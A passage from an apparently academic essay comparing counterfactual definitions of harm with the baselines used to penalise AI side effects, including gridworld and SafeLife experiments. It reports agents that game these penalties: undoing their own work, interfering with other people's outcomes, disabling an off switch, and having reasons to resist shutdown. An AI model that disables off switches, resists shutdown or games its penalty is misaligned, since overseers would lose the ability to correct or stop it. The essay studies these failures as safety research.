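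Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard the choice as part of the question, just as a drug trial has to specify what it compares the drug with. If a doctor neglects to give the treatment that guidelines require, the natural default is that treatment, so her neglect counts as harm. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, so he harms nobody by doing nothing. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on views about duty that the formula takes as an input.

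### Agents that ignore harm

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores only the context, the action and the outcome that occurs. Expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback are both factual. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theoretical result is that, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a policy that is best by that objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. The result assumes that the user cares enough about outcomes that no relevant action is better than another regardless of what follows. An agent that maximises U − λh never takes a strictly harmful action.

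The theorem proves only that a bad change exists, not that it is likely. If the agent maximises the user's expected utility, the problem can arise only when another action has the same expected utility as the chosen one, because none has higher. Suppose a drug saves 10% of patients and kills another 10% who would have recovered without it. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between giving the drug and withholding it, so it may give it. An agent with a different objective may also lose some of the user's expected utility.

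The guarantee for harm-averse agents also holds only relative to the chosen default. If the default is treatment 2, a harm-averse agent chooses treatment 2. Measured against no treatment, that choice is strictly harmful, because treatment 1 has the same survival rate and harms nobody.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and get the $80 back. An agent that penalises variance never takes the free $10, and cancels if it is cautious enough. An agent that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone takes the $10 if λ is above about 12 and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20. If cancelling were the default instead, leaving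 the investment alone would have an expected harm of about $31.

They also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to trial data and a zero dose as the default. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the most effective dose, they could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2%.

### A default utility instead of a default action

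In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor has clearly harmed her, but if prescribing the standard drug is the default, the formula compares the act with itself and gives zero harm.

Their definition uses a default utility d, a level of well-being that need not result from any particular action. An act harms someone if her utility ends up below d and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. For causation, they use a definition by Halpern, which requires that the alternative lead to the better outcome when the modeller holds some set of other facts as they actually were. That set may be empty, and the test is then whether the better outcome would have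 happened but for the act.

This fixes the doctor case, provided that d is the utility of a patient without the reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that their formula handles the case too. They argue that the question is what the drug did to the patient, so the default should be no treatment, and that a harm of zero for the default action means only that the action is no worse than itself. This is a fair defence of the formula, although it leaves more work for whoever picks the default.

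Someone still has to choose the level d. Ann's idling leaves Ben at 0, and she could have given him 5 by helping. If d is 0, she hasn't harmed him, but if d is 1, his payoff in her absence, she has. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d, and they count it as an advantage that people who disagree about euthanasia can express this as a disagreement about the default.

The modeller also has to list the alternatives. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. The system assumes that its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for the collision and 1 for no injury. The default is also 1. By their definition the car harmed him, but they reserve the term "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not have turned out worse.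 If the only alternative was to do nothing, hitting the fence was not strict harm. Bob claims that the system could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If he is right, hitting the fence was strict harm. He and the manufacturer may therefore agree on the default and still disagree about whether the car strictly harmed him.

### When something else would have done the same damage

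Two objections to the counterfactual comparative account recur, and *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) lists both among five serious ones. One is preemption, in which an act causes damage that something else would otherwise have caused. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by the simple account the heart attack did him no harm.

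Suppose that Ann breaks Ben's pump, and that a vandal would have broken it an hour later if she hadn't. Ben loses 6 either way, so the harm is zero when measured against Ann doing nothing. The backup assassin caused the same difficulty for Bennett's test of making and allowing.

Both formal accounts deal with it by holding part of the situation fixed. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the vandal did not break the pump. Ben would then have had 0 if Ann had idled, so she caused his loss. Richens and colleagues have a second version of their formula that counts an act's effect only along chosen causal paths. If they ignore Ann's effect on the vandal, the harm is 6.

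The modeller then has to decide which effects of an action to count. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking $2. In the other, a sharpshooter kills a captive painlessly because his captor is about to torture him to death. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob, while the sharpshooter arguably did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get these verdicts by ignoring the effect on the second thief but counting the effect on the captor. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

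Their own definition leaves less freedom, because any set of facts that would establish causation is enough, but it can count too much as harm. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to save him. A sniper shoots the soldier dead. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so nothing the officer could have done would have kept him alive. But if we hold fixed the fact that this other sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so by this definition the officer harmed the soldier.

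Both complaints seem right. Causal models show which facts a verdict depends on, but we can't determine from the equations which facts to hold fixed. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* starts from the alternatives instead, and attributes the problem of preemption to a failure to see that only some alternatives are relevant to the question being asked.

### When someone merely fails to help

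The other objection is that the simple account treats a failure to benefit someone as harm. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him.

Defaults solve this. If the default is that Robin gets no clubs, not giving them to him does no harm. Beckers and colleagues then replace the clubs with a tip for a waiter. They think a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure and the utilities can be identical in both places, so only the default explains the different verdicts. The default comes from custom here, as it did in the theories of normality.

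Klocksiem later proposed that harm can occur without anyone having done it. Robin's missing clubs would then be a harm to him that Batman did not do. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, raise three sets of problems for this proposal. The proposal also brings back the question of what counts as doing, which Bennett and Donagan answered differently.

A single default utility makes it hard to tell who did harm when several people act. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs and Eve robs Bob. Eve would not have dared to rob him if he had been holding a club. To count the robbery as harm, d must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice has harmed him too, since giving him a club would have prevented the loss. Setting a default action for each person avoids this. If Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is to rob nobody, only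 Eve has harmed Bob. Default actions therefore seem better for assigning responsibility among several people.

### Whether trials can measure harm

The harm figures for the two treatments depend on the patients' three traits, which a trial doesn't reveal. A trial measures only survival rates, which are 50% untreated and 80% with either treatment. With these rates, the expected harm of each treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if the 20% who die under treatment would all have died untreated, and 0.2 if they would all have lived. A larger trial would make the survival rates more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Even if doctors could recognise every death from an allergic reaction, they wouldn't know which of those patients would have recovered untreated.

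Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, therefore distinguish counterfactual harm from interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in the interventionist sense if it lowers expected utility for patients with the same known features. An ideal trial can measure interventionist harm, and neither treatment in the example causes it. They argue that this definition also fits medical ethics better, because doctors rarely know what would have happened to a particular patient and have to follow a standard of care based on average results.

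Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected to leaving counterfactuals out. They add records of patients who chose their own treatment to the trial data, which can narrow the range of possible harm rates. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that both analyses lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The dispute matters mainly when someone gives harm extra weight, which the counterfactual definition was meant to allow.

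Richens and colleagues accept that their formula needs a causal model and suggest upper bounds on harm when the model is unknown. They get a definite figure for aripiprazole by assuming that the same random terms apply to a patient at every dose. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses an AI system's observed behaviour to bound how much harm the system, given its beliefs, could expect from a decision relative to a baseline decision.

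Researchers also disagree about whether extra weight on harm makes sense. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must play with a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. She should obviously switch. If the two guns are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that switching saves her and a 5/42 chance that it kills her when she would otherwise have lived. But if a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, switching scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this rule she should keep the more dangerous gun.

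Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that when the randomness lies in the treatment, one should compare the survival probabilities before applying the extra weight. Switching then has a positive score of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail for 1/6 and 1/7 of patients because of different genetic conditions. Switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so reluctance to switch is easier to understand. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also allows for real chance, because its theory of counterfactuals doesn't assume that hidden facts settle every outcome in advance.

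Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if they are defined over what would have happened under each option, not just what did happen. They also apply the roulette numbers to a bail hearing. Cash bail prevents some new arrests but causes others, and a judge might reasonably care more about the arrests that the state's intervention causes. They also show that comparing the probabilities first is ambiguous, because equivalent ways of writing the original utility can then lead to different choices of gun.

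Although the harm formula can be coherent, data can't always determine expected harm. Koch and colleagues report an earlier proof that data can determine expected counterfactual utility in every case only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. The harm formula isn't such a sum, because its shortfall depends jointly on the same patient's outcomes under two options. With only two options, such as treating and not treating, any utility of this additive form ranks policies exactly as some ordinary utility would, so an ordinary utility can reproduce the effect of any harm penalty that trials can always measure.

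Adding a third treatment means that a default must again be chosen. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible results, from worst to best, as death, extensively drug-resistant infection, multidrug-resistant infection, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

| Treatment | Results |
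|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects |

Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of the patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud blame this partly on counting small and large harms equally, and prefer to rank treatments by expected utility.

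The cycle also depends on changing the default after each trial. If the default remains no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and weak ones at least two thirds, so the clinic has no reason to make the second switch. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the measurement of harm to decisions over time, defines harm for each pair of actions and so leaves open which action to compare against. A fixed default gives a consistent ranking, but it can become outdated. Once strong antibiotics are standard care, a patient whose doctor withholds them may reasonably say that the doctor harmed her, but the harm is zero when measured against no treatment.

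## Baselines for penalising an AI system's side effects

The harm formula requires knowing how well off each person would be under the default. The designer of an AI system can rarely supply this information for everything the system might disturb. She can tell a robot that carries boxes not to break the vase in the hall, but she won't think of every other object in its way. Researchers who work on side effects therefore penalise change itself. The system receives a reward for its task, minus a penalty for differences between the actual state of the world and a baseline.

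Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote a goal that penalises impact as U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R is the size of the system's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They had very powerful systems in mind, such as one whose only goal is to filter spam and which could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They capped u but not R, so that success at the task can't make up for a very large impact.

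Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper that they revised in 2019, apply the penalty at every step. At each step the world is in some state, such as a particular arrangement of the robot, the boxes and the vase. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, which may also depend on chance and on other people. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ and the next state is sₜ₊₁, it receives

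r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight of the penalty.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Suppose one robot can save a little time by breaking a vase in its path, while another has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small reward for saving time but not the large reward for making the omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the robot's owner wanted it.

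### Three baselines

Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the noop, which amounts to being off for that step. The three common baselines at step t are then:

- Starting-state baseline: bₜ = s₀, the state in which the agent began.
- Initial inaction baseline: bₜ = Iᵗ(s₀), the result of t noops in a row from the start.
- Stepwise inaction baseline: bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁), the result of a noop in place of the last action only.

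In their review of the field in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that the two inaction baselines are random if the world involves chance.

The example of Ann and Ben shows how much these baselines can differ. Suppose Ben has 10 sacks of grain and eats 2 a week. As in the earlier payoffs, Ann adds 5 sacks in a week when she helps and destroys 6 when she harms him. If she had never moved in, the water she draws would have given him 1 extra sack a week. She helps in the first week and does nothing in the second.

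| Ben's sacks | End of week 1 | End of week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 13 | 11 |
| Starting-state baseline | 10 | 10 |
| Initial inaction baseline | 8 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 8 | 11 |
| Absence baseline | 9 | 8 |

Suppose Ann loses β for every sack between the actual number and the baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, if she idles in the second week, she still loses 5β because of her earlier help. If she harmed Ben that week, he would have 5 sacks, only 1 away from the baseline of 6. She would lose β for that difference and 1 directly from harming him, so harming him is better for her than idling whenever β is above 1/4. This is called offsetting: an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, she would lose 1 + 6β by harming him and nothing by idling.

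The starting-state baseline creates a different problem, interference, where an agent prevents changes that other people or nature would have caused. If Ann idles in both weeks, Ben eats 4 sacks and she is penalised for the change. She could avoid the penalty by locking his barn.

### Idle or never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI never turns on. They imagine that the start signal travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of being interrupted. The AI should act so that the probable future given that the signal arrives is not too different from the probable future given that it doesn't.

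A baseline in which the system was never switched on can differ from one in which it is on but takes only noops (actions that do nothing), because people respond to a system's presence as well as to its actions. Suppose a hospital has a robot that delivers medicine at night, and a porter who does the job when the robot is off. One night the robot is on but does nothing. The porter sees its lights and assumes it will make the deliveries, so the medicine stays in the pharmacy. If the robot had never been switched on, the porter would have delivered the medicine.

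The two baselines give opposite results here. Delivering the medicine is a large effect compared with a night of noops, but it changes almost nothing compared with the robot never having started. Under that second baseline, standing idle has the larger effect because it leaves patients without their medicine. In the table, if Ann idles in both weeks, Ben ends up with 6 sacks, which matches the initial inaction baseline but is 2 below the absence baseline. An agent with an absence baseline may therefore have no action that avoids the penalty.

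Armstrong and Levinstein try to close this gap by putting the AI in a sealed box that hides whether it is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its "mere existence". They also worry that news of the AI having done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Their baseline, a world in which the AI fails to start, is not quite a world without the AI. As they mention in a footnote, if the activation signal failed, the people in charge would probably suspect a fault and try again.

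Naiff and Goel accept either version of initial inaction, whether the system does nothing or was never there, and suggest an empty string as a possible do-nothing output. However, a user who gets an empty reply from a chatbot is in a different position from one who never had a chatbot and asked a colleague. The do-nothing baseline is easier to compute because it requires only a model of what happens next if the agent does nothing, while the absence baseline requires predicting how people would have organised their work without the system.

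### Measuring the distance from the baseline

The deviation measure can hide or expose a baseline's faults, so the experiments compare several measures. The simplest is unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), where R(s; b) measures how easily the agent can get from its actual state s back to the baseline state b. Without discounting, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching b. With discounting, R also falls as the number of steps needed increases. Unreachability is at its maximum of 1 once the agent cannot return to b, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another hundred.

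Relative reachability looks at all the states the agent could go to next:

d(s; b) = average over all states x of max{R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0}

If a world has 20 states, the agent might be able to reach all of them from the baseline. If it can now reach only 15, the undiscounted penalty is 5/20 = 0.25. Breaking more vases makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty.

Attainable utility, which Krakovna and colleagues take from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions. For each function, it compares the most reward the agent could collect from s with the most it could collect from b, then averages the absolute differences. In this form it counts both gains and losses in ability, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Either measure can be defined to count only losses or both, and the choice matters for off switches.

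The stepwise baseline on its own misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a step later. When it eventually falls off the end, it also falls in the baseline, so there is no difference to penalise. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts. They simulate a future of noops from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the two futures, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the state k steps ahead.

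Suppose that a state scores 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it isn't, that γ is 0.9, and that the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. The rollout from the actual state scores 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The rollout from the baseline, where the vase stays off the belt, scores 1. The agent is penalised for the difference of 0.81 immediately, before the vase breaks.

### The gridworld experiments

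Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents were very simple by current standards and used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, learned by trial and error. They explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then ran for 1,000 more without exploring. A perfect model of the world supplied the result of each noop.

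For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance. They report averages over 20 random seeds. Performance is a score that the agent doesn't see, with 1 for the behaviour the designer wants and 0 for the undesired behaviour.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. One route leaves the dish alone and another knocks it off the belt, and both take the same number of steps. With the starting-state baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility knocked the dish off the belt and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, every measure led to near-optimal performance, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. Unreachability avoided interference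 even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. The agent could never get back to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum, whichever route it took.

In the vase world, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. Under the initial inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt once it has its points. Agents with discounted unreachability or relative reachability did this and scored 0. Undiscounted measures avoided the problem if they counted only losses, because taking the vase off is reversible and so incurred no penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, all the measures worked well. The agent is penalised only once for moving the vase, in the same step that earns the reward,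 so it gains nothing by moving it back. The starting-state baseline also worked, because the vase was intact at the start.

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the bad baselines caused harmful behaviour that was mostly absent without a penalty. Some penalties helped in a third world, where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner and the agent can't get it out. Agents without a penalty took that path and scored 0. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties prevented this under all three baselines, but the unreachability penalty didn't prevent it under any of them.

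β was chosen using the hidden score, so each result shows a penalty at the best of the eight weights tried. A score of 0 is therefore strong evidence against a combination, because no weight did better. A score near 1 is weaker evidence in a combination's favour, because a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to tune with.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried a world in which the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled the switch, probably because doing so is irreversible. With the initial inaction baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility disabled it if the measure counted only losses, but left it alone if the measure counted gains too. This is probably because the agent gets shut down in the baseline, so disabling the switch gives it more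 options and takes none away. But counting gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people would want. Krakovna and colleagues have no results of their own for the stepwise baseline here, because their method of computing rollouts assumes a world without chance.

### A baseline for chaotic worlds

In a chaotic world, inaction may have no single outcome. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns in certain places. Nearby green patterns do not affect its score, and the test is whether the agent leaves them intact. Some boards also contain spawners, which create living cells at random. Doing nothing on such a board can produce a different state each time,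 so a penalty based on one of those states would penalise the agent for differences caused by chance.

Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare two whole distributions. They run an untouched copy of the board up to the time the agent finished, then record its next 1,000 states. They also record the next 1,000 states of the board the agent left behind. For each type of cell, they calculate how often it occupies each square in each sample. They then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two patterns, which is roughly the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Moving a pattern a short way counts as a small effect, and creating a new one counts as much as bringing it from far away.

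Using one long run instead of many separate ones assumes that, over time, the board visits its typical states about as often as they are likely to occur. Wainwright and Eckersley think this holds well enough on small boards. The samples are also noisy. On boards with random elements, two samples of pure inaction differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take 4,000 states.

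Armstrong and Levinstein faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. In their example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which changes his vote and decides a very close election. They don't want to count that as a high impact, since many other small things could have swung the result. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, using a rough description of the world with perhaps billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

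SafeLife uses its baseline to grade agents but not to train them, because it takes a lot of computation and an agent trained on the same measure could learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. Wainwright and Eckersley list a drawback for every common baseline for training, including the danger of doing nothing at the wrong moment, and say the choice among them is an unsolved problem.

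### What the baseline filters out

Krakovna gave her reason for using such baselines in a 2020 online discussion, after a commenter asked whether an impact measure should treat a good default differently from a terrible one. She replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It filters out effects that the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with them. To specify what should happen, people would have to give instructions for each environment, which impact measures are meant to spare them. She argued that if someone dies while a system is undeployed, the death is not part of the system's impact.

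*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, rather than a standard for evaluating performance.

This is a good argument against the starting-state baseline, which treats Ben's meals as Ann's doing. It is also a reply to the complaint that a hypothetical world is irrelevant to the real one, because separating an agent's effects from everything else requires some idea of what would have happened without the agent.

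But the argument doesn't determine which hypothetical world to use, because each baseline filters out what Ann did not cause, in a different sense of "cause". At the end of the second week, Ben's grain is 5 sacks above the initial inaction baseline, level with the stepwise baseline and 3 above the absence baseline. All three figures are correct. Ann's conduct since the start has added 5 sacks, her last action has added none, and her living next door has added 3.

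The argument also does not explain why the stepwise baseline is better than initial inaction in the vase world. The agent did cause the vase to survive, and the initial inaction baseline correctly attributes this to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues object to the agent then breaking a vase its designer wanted to keep. Their objection is a judgement about what should happen, which the hidden performance score encodes. The judgement is obvious, but it means that the choice of baseline does not rest on causation alone.

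The designer's purpose is a better basis for choosing a baseline. Someone deciding whether to use a system at all has reason to compare its effects with a world in which it never ran, because she can leave it off. If she is instead deciding whether to let it take one more action, she has reason to compare that action with a noop. These reasons support different baselines, and both come from outside the formal problem, as they must.

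### Baselines in recent work

The stepwise baseline is still in use. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly and doesn't penalise doing nothing. In their gridworlds, an agent has to reach a goal, and smashing a vat may clear the agent's path or free a person trapped inside.

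In one layout, agents that trained on the task alone rescued the person in 98.7% of the final episodes, because the vat stood on the shortest route. When Tong and colleagues added a penalty for side effects, the rate fell to 0.3%. The person would have stayed in the vat if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurred no penalty for leaving her there. They raised the rate to 99.8% by adding a separate reward for leaving others better off than inaction would. This fits Krakovna's view of what a baseline is for. The inaction baseline kept a harm that the agent had not caused out of the penalty, and the reason to help had to come from another part of the reward.

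Other recent work compares an agent's actions with a safe action instead of with inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty so that several overseers, which may be smaller AI models, score each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and for a baseline action, which can be a noop but doesn't have to be. In tests on text games with no do-nothing option, the baseline is the available action with the fewest ethical violations. In a programming test, it is the software patch from the agent's briefest attempt.

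Overman and Bayati's guarantees assume that the baseline action itself causes no loss. They tried four baselines in the programming test, and the rate of harmful patches stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target with each. This suggests that the method controls the error rate across these baselines, but it doesn't show that the patches were equally useful.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a theoretical working paper on insurance for AI agents, proposes charging for each action according to how much riskier it is than a "safe default". The default is the action that serves the same intention with the least outside commitment. For example, the default is saving a draft instead of sending an email, or recording a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table. A contract fixes these defaults in advance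 so that the operator can't see the charge first and then pick the baseline that makes it smallest.

Neither approach needs a theory of inaction, but both give up part of what Krakovna wanted from a baseline. Somebody has to decide which action is safe in each setting, much as a hospital decides on a standard of care. The penalty then measures how far the agent departs from an approved course of action, rather than only the changes the agent has caused.

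## Where the do-nothing baselines fail

Designers have good reasons to replace the noop with an approved action. When the penalty compares an agent with an idle version of itself, an agent maximising reward minus penalty can often score well by doing things the designer does not want.

### Effects already in motion

The stepwise baseline resets after every action, so whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the baseline. Inaction rollouts partly correct for this by penalizing a delayed effect in the step that causes it, but they don't cancel the penalty if the agent later prevents the effect.

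*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) repeats an example from Krakovna and colleagues. An agent that has to go shopping opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollouts predict the broken vase as soon as the door opens, and the agent is penalized then, whether or not it later closes the door.

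Suppose Ann wants to go to market, which is worth 10 to her, and the path runs through Ben's gate. If she leaves the gate open, goats will get in overnight and eat 6 sacks of his grain. The effort of shutting it reduces her payoff by 1. She also loses β for each sack Ben falls below the baseline.

| Ann's plan | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
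| Goes, leaves the gate open | 10 − 6β | 10 − 6β |
| Goes, shuts the gate | 9 − 6β | 9 |

Under the stepwise baseline, Ann always scores 1 higher by leaving the gate open than by shutting it. A larger β lowers both scores equally, and if β is large enough, she prefers to stay at home. If the penalty also counts improvements, shutting the gate lowers her score by another 6β, because it saves grain that would be lost if she did nothing. Under the initial inaction baseline, the gate never opened, so she shuts it whenever β is above 1/6.

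In a more serious example that Krakovna gave in 2020, an agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed, so a noop carries it forward. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. When it nears the light, a noop would also keep the car moving, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, while braking delays the reward. No value of β makes the agent set off and then stop. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car is still parked and the pedestrian unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

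A better deviation measure would not solve this. It should penalize hitting a pedestrian more than making a pigeon fly off, but under the stepwise baseline the larger penalty would still come when the car accelerates, and braking would not remove it.

### Which effects an agent should undo

Shutting the gate and braking are both forms of offsetting, as was putting the rescued vase back on its conveyor belt in the previous section. Whether offsetting is desirable depends on how the effect relates to the task. The agent should close a door it opened only to get to the shop, but it should not undo the vase's survival, which was the purpose of the rescue. The stepwise baseline gives no reason to undo either effect, and the initial inaction baseline gives a reason to undo both.

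Krakovna proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of once on completion. In the two-week example, Ann helped Ben in the first week, and in the second she could reduce her penalty by destroying his grain. Suppose she now also earns w in the second week if Ben still has the extra grain. Idling scores w − 5β and harming him scores −1 − β, so she leaves the grain alone if w is above 4β − 1. With β at 1, any w above 3 is enough. The penalty is meant for things designers can't list, but they have to specify what the agent should achieve anyway, so Krakovna argued that it is reasonable to rely on the reward here.

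Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, states in which the task is done can have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore those effects. If w covers the penalty for 5 sacks of help, it also covers the penalty for 5 sacks of damage to someone else. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns rewards along the way. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The third objection seems the most serious, since a system that resists shutdown is worse than one that puts a vase back.

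They suggest using a causal graph of the task instead. The agent would leave alone whatever the goal state causes, such as the intact vase, and could undo everything else. This matches the intuitive distinction well, but it requires a causal graph and a goal state, and they leave open the question of extending it to other tasks.

For tasks with occasional rewards, another repair restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives one. Once the agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, the vase is off the belt in the new baseline, so putting it back counts as a deviation. Until Ann reaches the market, the gate is still shut in her baseline, so she has a reason to close it behind her. But the repair depends on the order of events. If she could shut the gate only on her way home, she would already have her reward, and the open gate would be part of the new baseline. Rollouts at the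 restart would penalize her for the lost grain, but she would have no reason to save it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

A cleaning robot that stops moving is usually harmless. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. This is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which starts from a moving car at every step. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver at speed.

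If the baseline contains a disaster, the agent can do a lot of damage without a penalty. Suppose Ann has taken charge of a pump that will flood Ben's barn and ruin 6 sacks of his grain if she does nothing. If she runs the pump properly and steals 6 sacks, Ben has as much grain as if she had done nothing. A penalty based only on how his grain compares with the baseline would therefore be zero, despite the theft. Similarly, a car could injure a cyclist without a penalty if doing nothing would have led to something at least as bad.

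A penalty that also counts improvements creates a different problem on a winding road. Each time the agent steers around a bend, a noop leads to a crash in the rollout, so the agent is penalized for avoiding that crash. If each crash counts as 6, the penalty for a road with 20 bends is 120β. If the car had started out parked, the initial inaction baseline would contain no crash, and the agent could take the bends without these penalties.

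The rollouts add another difficulty because they assume the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing in the simulated future. They propose simulating the agent's current policy instead. That would let the driver keep steering after each turn, but the penalty would then depend on a policy that changes as the agent learns.

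The agent's expected behaviour might be a better baseline than inaction in some cases. People who let an agent drive expect it to keep driving, and the porter in the previous section leaves the deliveries to the hospital robot because it is there. But if everyone expects a delivery van to knock over bins, this baseline lets it do so without a penalty. Using what people are entitled to expect instead would mean specifying what should happen in each setting, which Krakovna wanted impact measures to avoid. The example of the dozing guard raised the same conflict between what is usual and what is required.

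### When every action changes everything

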